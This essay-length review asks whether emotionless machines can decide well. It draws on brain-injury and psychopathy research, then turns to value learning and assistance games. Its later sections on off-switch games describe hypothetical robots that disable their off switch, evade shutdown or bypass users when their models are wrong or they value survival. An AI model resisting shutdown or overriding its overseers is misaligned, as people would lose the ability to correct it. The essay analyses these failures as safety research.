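Part of Heyns's case is about the quality of decisions. Human soldiers can be depraved, he writes, but they sometimes show grace and compassion beyond what the law requires. Robots calibrated to the legal minimum would never exceed it. That is a serious objection to such robots, but engineers could in principle answer it by building ones that spare more people than the law demands.

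His argument also extends beyond weapons. He says most legal and moral codes assume that humans should make decisions that take life or expose people to "other grave consequences". A machine may act as a line umpire in sport, but courts have not used them to reach verdicts, and legal systems are reluctant to try people in their absence. This suggests that people may have a claim to face a human being when someone decides something serious about them.

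The objection that machines wrong people applies most to decisions that people cannot refuse and least to voluntary advice. A defendant cannot decline the court's decision, and an enemy soldier has no say in what attacks him. But a patient who asks a program which treatment suits him, when he could have asked a doctor, has chosen his adviser, and it is hard to see how the program wrongs him if its advice is good.

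### What argument alone can settle

Philosophical argument can show, without experiments, that two inferences fail. We can't infer that a decider with no stake in the outcome will decide badly, since courts require judges to have no stake. Nor can we infer from a system's good record that it wrongs nobody, since people who object to the racist soldier already accept that his record is good.

Weighing a wrong against better results is harder. Heyns treats the wrong as overriding, while Purves and his colleagues think that saving enough lives could outweigh it. More data on error rates would show how much worse the results would be if people avoided the wrong in a given case, but not whether they should accept those results. Surveys can show how many people would accept a machine's decision, but a majority could still be mistaken about whether it is fair to the rest.

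Philosophers also cannot work out by reflection whether feelings have a practical role that nothing else could fill. Véliz and Semler agree that people rely on their feelings to notice harm and to act on it, but disagree about whether another mechanism could do the same. Whether a particular system has such a mechanism is an empirical question. Semler uses the philosopher Alison Hills's list of the abilities that make up moral understanding, which include following someone else's explanation of why an act is wrong, explaining it in one's own words, and reaching the right conclusion in a similar case. Researchers can test for all of these. A moral zombie would pass these tests, so passing would not persuade Véliz that a system is a moral agent, but it would be evidence against the prediction that a system without feelings must decide badly.

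Evidence about that prediction can also come from people who have lost much of their emotional response to other people's harm through brain injury but still know right from wrong. They are an imperfect comparison with a machine because they are conscious and most of them had normal emotional responses for years before the injury.

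## Brain-injury and psychopathy studies of people who know but do not feel

### Patient EVR

The best-known of these patients is a man researchers call EVR. He was a successful accountant, and *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* describes him as happily married, with two children, and a leader in his community. At 35 he developed a tumour at the base of his frontal lobes, and the operation to remove it damaged his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region above the eyes near the midline of the brain. Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio published his case in 1985.

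EVR's memory and intelligence were still above average after the operation, but *Executive function in high-functioning autism* reports that he divorced twice in two years, drifted from job to job, and went bankrupt after joining a risky business venture with a partner of doubtful reputation. He also struggled with small decisions. *Economic and social values in the brain* quotes an early description in which he took hours to decide where to eat because he would discuss each restaurant's seating plan and the details of its menu.

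In 1991, Jeffrey Saver and Damasio tested whether EVR's difficulties arose because he could no longer foresee how his choices would turn out. They described social problems and ethical dilemmas to him, and his solutions were about as good as other people's. Damasio later wrote that EVR, after listing plenty of sensible options, said he still wouldn't know what to do.

EVR could therefore predict consequences, at least when asked. He was also risking his own marriage and savings, so his case suggests that having something to lose is not enough to make a decider careful. His deficit lay somewhere between knowing what would happen and acting on it.

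The tests were easier than life in one respect, though, because the examiner's short description of each problem included the facts that mattered and left out unimportant details like the seating plan. EVR may have been good at solving such problems but bad at noticing which facts were important when nobody had selected them for him.

### Feelings as warnings

Damasio's explanation is the *somatic marker hypothesis* ("somatic" means bodily). Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, describe a somatic marker as a feeling that a person has learned to connect with the predicted outcome of a choice. The process goes roughly like this:

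1. A choice turns out badly, and the person reacts emotionally, with bodily changes such as sweating.
2. The brain learns to associate that reaction with choices of the same kind.
3. When the person next considers such a choice, some of the reaction comes back, either in the body or only in the brain's representation of the body.
4. The reaction works as an alarm and steers the person away, sometimes before they can say why.

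Good outcomes leave markers that attract people. On this account, a patient with ventromedial damage can picture bankruptcy well but feels no alarm at the thought.

The researchers needed a way to measure the problem, because EVR did so well on ordinary tests. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1994), in *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex*, introduced what became known as the Iowa Gambling Task. A player gets $2,000 in play money and turns over cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card pays something, but some cards also carry a penalty. The player doesn't know the penalties in advance, or that the game will end after 100 cards. The first ten cards of each deck work out as follows:

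| Deck | Gain on each card | Penalties in ten cards | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, of $150 to $350 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One, of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, of $50 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One, of $250 | +$250 |

Decks A and B pay twice as much per card as C and D, but players lose an average of $25 a card on A and B and gain $25 on C and D. Someone who drew only from A and B would lose $2,500 over the game, more than the original loan.

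Bechara and colleagues compared EVR and six patients who had similar damage with 44 healthy people. The healthy players tried all the decks, favoured A and B for a while, and then moved to C and D. The patients kept going back to A and B. Nine people with damage in other parts of the brain played like the healthy group, so brain damage in general did not explain the difference. EVR did no better when he played again a month later, the day after that, and six months later, whereas healthy players improved with practice.

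Bechara and colleagues tested whether the patients were greedy for the $100 gains or didn't mind penalties by reversing the game, so that the penalties came at once and the rewards came later. The patients seemed to respond more to the immediate penalties than to the later rewards. The researchers concluded that the patients were insensitive to future consequences of either kind.

To look for a bodily warning signal, the same team then measured skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly, and interrupted the game to ask players what they knew about it. In *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), they reported that healthy people began to sweat before risky choices, and to choose well, before they could say which decks were risky. The patients never developed this anticipatory response. Some worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing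 badly.

Some patients in the experiment knew the right strategy and didn't follow it. That finding matters more to whether a system without feelings can decide well than the experiment's famous claim that the body reacts before the person consciously knows the right strategy.

### What the card players knew

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that healthy players had known more than they said. Bechara's team had asked players open questions, such as how they felt about the game. Maia and McClelland asked 20 students to rate each deck, estimate its average result, and name the deck they would pick if they could keep only one. They asked another 20 students the original questions.

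At every interruption, starting after 20 cards, most students who got the detailed questions could identify one of the decks that had been best for them so far. Those who chose well could nearly always give figures that justified the choice. The students reported the right strategy more reliably than they followed it. If they already knew which decks were good, that knowledge is enough to explain their choices, without an unconscious bodily signal.

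Maia and McClelland also questioned what the sweating meant. In the original game, the bad decks had both the worst and the most variable results. When Tomb and colleagues changed the game so that the good decks varied more, players sweated more before choosing the good ones. The response may therefore reflect how much a player could win or lose on a card rather than whether the card is a good choice.

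Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, combined the detailed questions with skin measurements in 32 people who played for real money. After about 40 cards, most knew enough to choose well. Before that, their anticipatory sweating did not differ between good and bad decks.

Maia and McClelland also suggested that the patients may have trouble abandoning a habit that used to pay. The bad decks, A and B, look good at the start, and deck B pays $100 on each of its first eight cards before any penalty. Fellows and Farah tested this explanation by shuffling the cards to remove that early advantage, and patients with ventromedial damage then did about as well as healthy people. This result is strong evidence against a general blindness to the future.

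But it doesn't remove the gap between knowing and acting. In an earlier experiment by Rolls and colleagues, patients touched one pattern on a screen to win points and avoided another. When the researchers swapped the two patterns, the patients could report that the rule had changed but kept behaving as if it hadn't.

In their 2005 reply, Bechara and colleagues argued that the signal a person needs to stop a habit is itself emotional. They added that the hypothesis had only ever required that emotional signals help people act on what they know, not that the markers be unconscious. But the missing sweat response doesn't establish that emotional signals help in this way. As Maia and McClelland point out, an injury that disconnected knowledge from both behaviour and sweating would produce the same results, even if sweating had no influence on choices.

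Researchers still disagree about Damasio's hypothesis. *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making*, a review, reports that its defenders don't regard any of the criticisms as fatal. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* rejects the hypothesis, citing overwhelming evidence against an important role for the body in producing emotions. Even on Damasio's account, the brain has to evaluate an outcome before the body can react to it. A machine might therefore need the evaluation but not the bodily reaction.

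Intact emotions don't guarantee good play either. In *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*, Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2022) reexamined the students' individual choices and found that the group with the original questions had drawn from deck B 27 times on average but from deck A only 14 times. Both decks lose the same amount on average, but B wins nine times out of ten, and these frequent small wins misled the students even though they had healthy brains.

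Some decisions go better without the usual emotions. Damasio described a patient with ventromedial damage who drove calmly across an icy patch where other drivers had braked in panic and skidded. *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making* studied 17 patients with damage in or near this region and 33 healthy people and reported less biased choices after such damage.

### Judgements about harming other people

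EVR mostly harmed himself. To find out how such patients judge harm to others, Michael Koenigs and colleagues (2007) gave moral dilemmas to six people with ventromedial damage, 12 with damage elsewhere, and 12 healthy people. One dilemma asks whether to push a heavy man off a footbridge into the path of a runaway trolley, which would kill him but save five others. The six patients were more willing than the comparison groups to approve of such acts, in which someone must directly harm a victim to save more lives. When the harm was less direct or the answer more obvious, they judged much as other people did.

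*Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* cites several later studies that support the finding, including some on patients with head injuries or a form of dementia that affects the frontal lobes. In one of them, patients with ventromedial damage also had a weaker skin response to these dilemmas. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) found the reverse in people with damage to the hippocampus, a structure important for memory. Those patients were less willing than healthy people to sacrifice one person to save several, and their skin responses showed more emotional arousal.

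Feelings clearly influence these judgements. But many philosophers would defend sacrificing one person to save five, so approving of the push is not a mistake in the way that choosing deck A is. The experiments show that people with less emotional response judge some cases differently, but don't establish whether their judgements are worse.

These patients also don't behave like cold calculators. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Someone who only calculated their own gain would accept any offer above zero. *The role of social cognition in decision making* reports that patients with ventromedial damage were more likely than others to reject unfair offers, which cost them money. It concludes that a simple explanation based on altered emotional responses doesn't seem to work. It also points out that players win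 or lose real money, whereas people who answer questions about trolleys only say what ought to happen.

### Psychopaths who know the rules

Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose features include callousness, deceit and a lack of remorse. Clinicians usually diagnose it with a checklist of 20 characteristics. *Exploring the neural correlates of (altered) moral cognition in psychopaths* reports that its incidence is about 1% and that psychopaths commit a disproportionate share of crimes, especially violent ones.

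Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser (2010) gave moral dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders and compared their answers with those of other offenders and healthy people. All three groups showed the same pattern, judging it less permissible to harm someone through physical contact than from a distance, even when both acts would save more lives. The researchers concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care.

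With only 14 psychopaths, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference, and the wider evidence is mixed. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* cites four studies, including Cima's, in which psychopathy made no difference to people's answers, and three in which it made them more willing to sacrifice one person for many. The results might conflict because, as the paper's title suggests, people with strong psychopathic traits may agree with others about what is acceptable but differ in what they would choose to do.

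Another test asks people to distinguish moral wrongs, such as hitting someone, from breaches of convention, such as wearing pyjamas to work. *Psychopaths and blame* discusses a version by Aharoni and colleagues in which offenders knew that half the acts belonged in each category. A high overall psychopathy score did not predict worse performance. Intelligence explained 54% of the variation in answers, which the paper finds unsurprising because intelligent people can pick up patterns in how others use language. But offenders with the strongest emotional deficits did worse, which suggests intelligence was an imperfect substitute for feeling.

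*Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* compared judgements about frightening people with judgements about injuring them, and found that people with strong psychopathic traits also judged frightening others differently. The paper argues that standard dilemmas miss this difference because they test abstract principles, which people can apply by reasoning about the words. This lends some support to Véliz's view that understanding a harm requires feeling, though only when the harm is fear.

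Psychopaths mainly lack concern for others. They also want things, such as money or status, that often give them a reason to hurt people. An AI system might share their lack of feeling but have no such wants. Whether it would then harm people depends on what its training has led it to pursue.

### Emotions as a value function

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, has used a case much like EVR's to ask what AI systems may be missing. In the November 2025 podcast interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he told Dwarkesh Patel about a brain-damaged man who stopped feeling emotions. The man remained articulate and did well on tests, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever suggested that emotions affect people's *value function*, a running estimate of how well things are going.

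Value functions come from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. In the simplest version, a model works on a long problem and gets a score only at the end. Training then applies that score to every step, whether the step was good or bad. A value function estimates future reward along the way, much as a chess player who loses a piece for nothing knows before the game ends that something went wrong.

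The card game shows how little this requires. Suppose a program keeps a number *V* for each deck, starting at zero. After each card with net result *r*, it moves *V* a fraction *a* of the way towards *r*:

*V* (new) = *V* + *a*(*r* − *V*)

With *a* = 0.1, ten cards from deck B leave *V* at about −47 and ten from deck D leave it at about +8, so the program correctly chooses D. With *a* = 1, *V* depends only on the last card, which gives +100 for deck B and −200 for deck D, so the program goes back to B. According to Bechara and colleagues, Stout and colleagues found something similar when they analyzed the patients' choices mathematically, with the most recent outcome counting for more than the whole history.

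The program feels nothing with either setting. If emotion's job in this game is to keep a usable record of each deck's wins and losses, simple arithmetic can do it. Real decisions are harder because the value of a marriage, for example, doesn't come as a dollar figure, and a system has to estimate it in situations it has never met. Sutskever told Patel that a model might pick up something equivalent to emotional guidance from its training text, but that this was not obvious. He also thought that anything a system can do with a value function it can do without one, only more slowly.

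One weakness of his analogy is that EVR's brain had developed with working emotions and relied on them. The damage shows what that brain needed, but a system that never had emotions might evaluate its options in some other way. EVR's history also weakens the case for such a system, because he had learned how people treat each other while he could still feel. His good test results therefore don't show that anyone could learn this without feeling.

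People who suffered the damage in infancy are a closer comparison to AI systems. Anderson, Bechara and colleagues (1999), in *Impairment of social and moral behavior related to early damage*, studied two adults injured before they were 16 months old. One was run over by a vehicle at 15 months. She seemed to recover within days, but by age three she hardly responded to punishment. Both grew up with normal basic intelligence and severely impaired social behaviour. Unlike EVR, they also did badly on tests of social and moral reasoning. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that children need emotional responses to learn moral knowledge as well as to act on it. Language models learn from text by vast numbers of people who did have feelings, so only tests of the models can show whether they have the same difficulty.

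A value function would not make a system care about others, because it estimates whatever reward the designers have chosen. A better one might have saved EVR from bankruptcy, but it would also make a swindler more successful.

### Maternal instincts and artificial vulnerability

In August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, argued that people won't be able to keep control of AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. He proposed that developers therefore give these systems something like maternal instincts. His model was a mother and her baby, the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. He acknowledged that he didn't know how to build such instincts into an AI system.

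Even if developers succeeded in making a machine devoted to people, devotion would not be enough for it to know what a particular person values. The daughter who wanted to save her father's voice loved him but would still have chosen the wrong treatment. Mothers also overrule small children for the children's own good, and most adults do not want an adviser to treat them that way.

Kingson Man and Damasio (2019) suggested building robots from soft materials full of sensors, so that the robots could detect damage to their own bodies. Such a robot would have to keep its internal condition within safe limits, as an animal regulates its temperature and energy. Biologists call this *homeostasis*. Man and Damasio hoped that events would then matter to the robot because they could help or harm it.

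Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues (2023) warned that machines able to recognise people's emotions without sharing them could behave like sociopaths. They recommended building machines that are themselves vulnerable and whose own condition worsens when others suffer.

Naoto Yoshida and Man tested a simple form of this in simulations. They used reinforcement learning to train agents to keep their own internal state healthy, and gave them opportunities to help a partner. In one condition, an agent could observe its partner's state. In another, the partner's distress directly worsened the agent's own state. Across three simple environments, agents learned to help only when they had this direct connection.

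As in the studies of psychopaths, information about someone's need did not produce help. But this result follows almost automatically from how the agents earned their rewards, because an agent that gains nothing from its partner's health has no reason to learn to help, even when it can detect the problem. Designers could also reward an agent directly for its partner's health, without giving the agent any needs of its own. The simulations therefore support building in concern, but they don't show that concern requires vulnerability.

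Vulnerability could even make an agent less likely to act on its concern for others. Suppose an agent counts its partner's good at half the weight of its own, and that giving up some food would lower its own wellbeing by 3 units and raise the partner's by 5. It values the partner's gain at 2.5, so it keeps the food. An agent with the same concern and no needs would hand the food over, because it would lose nothing. A robot that treats damage to itself as bad also has a reason to resist when people try to switch it off.

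## The theory of learning what people value

A machine may not need a life of its own to serve someone's interests, if its designers make that person's good its only goal. But nobody can write this goal down in full. For example, the designers of a medical adviser can't list in advance what a year of being able to speak is worth to every patient who will use it. Computer scientists have therefore studied machines that start out uncertain about what a person values and learn it, and have worked out mathematically when such machines would serve people well.

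### Inferring values from choices

In ordinary reinforcement learning, designers supply a reward and the system works out how to behave. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers from a person's behaviour which reward that person seems to be pursuing. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts their two motives, which were to model how people and animals learn and to build agents that behave successfully. Engineers have since used the method to guide self-driving cars on roads the cars had never encountered.

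Take the patient from the invented example, who can have 10 years without speech or 8 years with it. If he picks surgery, and picks what is best for himself, then *w* (the worth of a year without speech) is at least 0.8. But people make mistakes, so researchers usually assume only that a person picks better options more often than worse ones. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the most common formula before criticising it:

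*P*(*c*) ∝ exp(*β* × E[*U*(*c*)])

The probability that someone chooses option *c* grows exponentially with its expected worth to them. The number *β* measures how reliable their choices are. When *β* is zero, they choose at random, and as it rises they come closer to always choosing the best option.

Suppose a program assigns equal probability to *w* being 0.9 or 0.7, and sets *β* at 1. A patient with *w* = 0.9 compares 9 good years with 8 and chooses surgery 73% of the time, while a patient with *w* = 0.7 chooses it 27% of the time. If this patient chooses surgery, the program should raise the probability that his *w* is 0.9 from 50% to 73%. A second, independent choice of the same kind would raise it to 88%. The program gets a usable estimate of how much he values speech, even though it has never had a voice.

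The estimate depends on knowing what the patient expects to happen. If he wrongly believes that surgery would give him 12 years, he will choose it even with a *w* of 0.7, because 8.4 is more than 8. A program that doesn't account for his mistake will underestimate how much he cares about speech.

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that a system can already predict the results of actions, and uses people's behavior to infer how much they value those results. This doesn't make the system care about them. A swindler could use the same calculation to find out which patients would pay most for a worthless cure.

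### Telling values from mistakes

The patient's wrong belief about surgery is one example of a general difficulty. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by two things nobody can observe directly. The reward *R* represents what the person wants, and the planner *p* turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's reasoning, habits and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, *p*(*R*), and many different pairs of planner and reward produce the same behaviour.

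Suppose a man chooses radiotherapy. Here are four explanations, again with invented numbers:

| Worth to him of surgery and radiotherapy | How he chooses | What he chooses | What would be best for him |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 8 | He takes the higher | Radiotherapy | Radiotherapy |
| 9 and 8 | Fear of the operation takes 2 off surgery, then he takes the higher | Radiotherapy | Surgery |
| −7 and −8 | He takes the lower | Radiotherapy | Surgery |
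| 0 and 0 | He takes radiotherapy out of habit | Radiotherapy | Either |

The third explanation is absurd, but no observation could refute it. Someone who always picks the worst option by the opposite values behaves exactly like someone who always picks the best option by the original ones. More data would show more precisely where the man switches from one treatment to the other, but it wouldn't rule out the third explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who already knows what the person would do in every situation, and even that observer can't tell which explanation is right.

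Scientists often deal with such cases by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce an explanation, and find that this doesn't work either. The absurd explanation is only slightly longer than the sensible one, since it needs little more than two minus signs. The explanation from habit is likely to be shorter than the sensible one, because it just lists what the man does without dividing his behaviour into wants and errors. (The argument depends on writing these programs in a "reasonable" language, and nobody has a settled definition of that.)

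The second row is difficult in practice because it isn't obvious that the man's fear is a mistake. McNeil and her colleagues counted lung cancer patients' aversion to immediate death as part of what the patients valued. Another analyst could agree with them on everything the patients had said and done, but call the same aversion a bias and recommend the operation.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or where they go wrong, which it can't get from observation alone. People constantly make such assumptions about each other, and often agree on who is being irrational. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) concludes that engineers must therefore either assume a model of how people choose or learn one from data. It does the second, training a system on examples of flawed behaviour paired with the correct reward. But somebody has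 to decide what the people in the examples really wanted, so the training data still contains normative assumptions.

A designer can assume that a calm, well-informed patient mostly means what he says, and few people would object. That assumption rules out the absurd explanation and the one based on habit. But it doesn't help with a frightened patient, who needs good advice most.

Inferring preferences from a patient's behavior doesn't help much if he hasn't yet found out what he wants. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods, including those that allow for human error, assume that a person behaves in a fixed way over time. It studies how to infer preferences from someone who is still learning. A patient who has never lived without speech is in that position, which is one reason to collect feedback both before and after people have seen an outcome.

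### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two other problems with having a machine watch people and copy their goals. The first is that the machine might adopt the goal as its own. A robot that sees someone reach for coffee every morning should learn to bring that person coffee, not to want coffee itself. The second is that a person doing a task efficiently often leaves out things the machine needs to learn. Someone teaching a robot to make coffee should show it where the spare beans are, even though that delays this morning's cup.

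Their solution is a game with two players, a human and a robot, which researchers now usually call an *assistance game*. It works like this:

1. The human has a goal, which a parameter *θ* (theta) represents. She knows *θ* and the robot doesn't, though the robot starts with some idea of which values are likely.
2. At each step both players see the state of the world, *s*, and each takes an action, *h* for the human and *r* for the robot.
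3. Both receive the same reward, *R*(*s*, *h*, *r*; *θ*), which depends on the human's goal.
4. The robot updates its beliefs about *θ* from what the human does, and the game continues.

The two players together try to maximise

E[ Σ *γ*ᵗ *R*(*s*ₜ, *h*ₜ, *r*ₜ; *θ*) ]

This is the expected total of the rewards over all steps *t*. The discount factor *γ*, a number from 0 to 1, makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1.

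The robot and the human receive the same reward, so the robot has a reason to learn her goal and she has a reason to teach it. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth *θ* to her and each staple is worth 1 − *θ*.

Suppose *θ* is 0.49, so she very slightly prefers staples. If she thought only about her own turn, she would make two staples, worth 1.02 in total, instead of one of each, worth 1. But the robot would then infer that she strongly prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She should give up 0.02 now to gain 4.1 later. A robot that assumed she was thinking only about her own turn, as ordinary inverse reinforcement learning does, would misread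 her, so it has to understand that she may be choosing what to make partly to show it what she values.

A robot that only watches a person also cannot tell two goals apart when the same action suits both. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) treats the robot as an active participant whose own actions can help settle which goal the person has, and finds exact solutions for cases in which a single step can remove the robot's uncertainty. A patient who can answer one clear question about his priorities roughly fits this description, but one who needs months to work out what he wants does not.

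The assistance game assumes prediction and concern, since the players know how their actions change the world and the rules define the robot's goal as the human's good. The game produces valuation, meaning that the robot learns what the human values, if its starting beliefs and its model of the human are good enough. The robot has no stakes, even though the theory describes the reward as shared. Its reward is only a number for ranking its actions, and only the human has to live with the staples when they turn out badly.

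### Letting people switch the machine off

Ordinary AI systems, not only vulnerable robots like Man and Damasio's, could have a reason to resist shutdown. Almost any goal gives a machine some reason to keep running because, as Russell puts it, a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether a machine's uncertainty about the human's values could cancel that reason.

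In their game, the robot is considering an action whose worth to the human is *U*. She knows *U*, but the robot has only a belief about it. The robot can act at once without consulting her, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off. Switching off is worth 0.

Say the robot believes that the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Its options come out as follows:

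- Acting at once yields 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1.
- Switching itself off yields 0.
- Waiting for a human who never makes a mistake yields 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, because she stops the action whenever it would be harmful.

The robot should wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the advantage of waiting Δ (delta) and define it as

Δ = E[*π*(*U*) × *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

where *π*(*U*) is the probability that the human allows an action worth *U*. Here Δ is 7 − 1 = 6. They prove that when the human is perfectly rational, Δ is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The robot doesn't need to value obedience for this to work. It waits because her decision contains information about *U* that it lacks.

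The robot is more willing to let the human decide because it has no stake in its own survival. If it also counted being off as a loss of *k* to itself, waiting for the infallible human would yield 7 − 0.3*k*, and once *k* was above 20 the robot would do better, by its own measure, to disable the switch. A robot that valued staying on would need a larger possible benefit to the human before it let her decide.

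Real people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, waiting yields

0.7 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.3 × 20 × *e* = 7 − 13*e*

This is more than 1 as long as *e* is below 6/13, or about 46%. The robot should therefore defer to someone who does only slightly better than a coin toss. If the person chooses at random, waiting yields 0.5, so the robot should act.

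The kind of error a reviewer makes matters as well as how often she makes it. If she approves everything, she adds nothing, because waiting for her is worth 1, the same as acting without her. If she blocks everything, waiting is worth 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people mostly make mistakes when little depends on the decision. That assumption is optimistic for medicine, since Susan's unwanted breast operation was a large mistake about something that mattered a lot to her.

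The 46% threshold is also high because this robot is so unsure whether the action is good. If it believed the action had a 0.95 probability of being good, acting would yield 8.5 and waiting would yield 9.5 − 10.5*e*, so it should defer only to someone who errs less than about 9.5% of the time. A robot that is certain should not defer to anyone who ever makes mistakes. Sometimes that is right. The researchers give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But the probabilities are the robot's own beliefs, which *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes as subjective, so an overconfident robot would also refuse to defer to competent adults.

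Making the robot as uncertain as possible wouldn't solve this, because it would keep proposing things that people don't want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the resulting loss grows as the robot has more actions to choose from. They also note that in their model the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. A robot that could learn about the human's values in some other way might disable its off switch, find out what it needed to know, and then decide for itself.

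### Robots with the wrong model

The off-switch game assumes that the robot wants what is good for the human. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that giving an AI system that goal is a difficult open problem. This is probably the theory's most important limit for deciding whether a machine with nothing at stake can be trusted. The game shows how a machine would act if it cared about a person but did not fully know what that person values. It does not show engineers how to make a machine care.

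*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), a paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), shows that a small error can be enough to cause failure. In its example, a robot can take either a safe action, worth 1 to everybody, or a risky one, worth 2 to half of all people and −50 to the other half. The robot doesn't know which kind of person it is serving, but it can learn this from her orders.

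In one case out of ten, a programmer has made a sign error, so the robot calculates that the risky action is worth 54 to the people it would actually harm. A person who would lose 50 can order the robot to take the safe action or shut down, but it will disobey her. Her orders can only teach it which kind of person she is, and under its faulty model the risky action is best for both kinds. The robot therefore harms her even after learning everything it was designed to learn.

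This happens in 5% of games and people lose 50 each time, an average loss of 2.5 per game. They can't gain more than 2 in any game, so they lose on average whatever orders they give.

For comparison, Carey then considers a robot that must shut down when someone tells it to, whatever it believes about their values. A person can order the safe action first and shut the robot down if it disobeys. This yields 1 when the robot works properly and 0 when it doesn't, or 0.9 on average. However, the faulty robot will take any route it can find that avoids the point where people can stop it.

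Designers include an off switch for when everything else has failed. A robot that obeys the switch only because it has a correct model of people's values will stop obeying when the model is wrong, which is when people need the switch most. Carey would prefer a switch that depends on one small component that engineers can check. This seems right for anything that can act on its own. The objection is weaker for a system that only gives advice, since a patient can ignore bad advice without stopping the machine.

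### When each side knows something different

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything the robot knows, and also knows her own values. But a doctor's computer may know far more than the patient about his chances. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens when each side has information that the other lacks.

In one of their examples, a woman wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. An AI assistant has a piece of code that works on only one version, and only the assistant knows which. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

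| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Her computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Her computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If the assistant always asks her, her best policy is to say yes only when she has version 2.0, which gives an average result of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The assistant does better if it runs the older code without asking her and checks with her only about the newer code, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4. So the assistant should sometimes bypass her, even though both players are rational and want the same thing.

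Reasonable attempts to make the assistant defer more can have the opposite effect. In a variant of the example, Garber and colleagues let the woman see her version number more precisely. This raises the best possible average result from 1 to 4/3, but the assistant has to ask her less often to achieve it.

In the original example, the assistant can solve the problem by telling her which code it has. She can then run it only when it matches her computer, for an average of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other side can safely make every decision. More limited communication doesn't guarantee this, and can even make the assistant defer less. Their results also assume that asking carries no penalty and that the human is rational.

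The theorem describes a medical adviser fairly well. The program has the forecast and the patient has *w*, so either he can tell the program his *w* and let it choose, or it can tell him the forecast and let him choose. In the invented example, all he needs from the program is the threshold of 0.8. Real forecasts are longer and less certain, and a patient may not know his own *w*, so in practice each will lack some of the other's information. The model gives a precise reason to put effort into explaining the forecast, even when the program could guess the patient's values well.

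### Assistance games on a larger scale

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only when the human had a handful of possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, in which an AI assistant helps a person build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft. Only the person can see the plan of the house. Both gain a point for each correct block and lose one for each incorrect block.

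A standard reinforcement learning method failed because the assistant's early guesses were mostly wrong and lost it points, so it learned to build almost nothing. The researchers then tried rewarding it only for the blocks it placed itself. This helped slightly, but it tied the reward to the assistant's own contribution instead of the human's goal. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might learn to stop the human from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

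The new method, AssistanceZero, separates the two parts of the problem. One part of its neural network predicts which block belongs in each place, and another predicts what the human will do next. During training, the assistant uses both predictions to plan ahead. In simulations it built about 26% of the house and reduced the human model's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert helper built 3%. Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, against 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. Players were impressed that when they broke one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero would often remove others like them.

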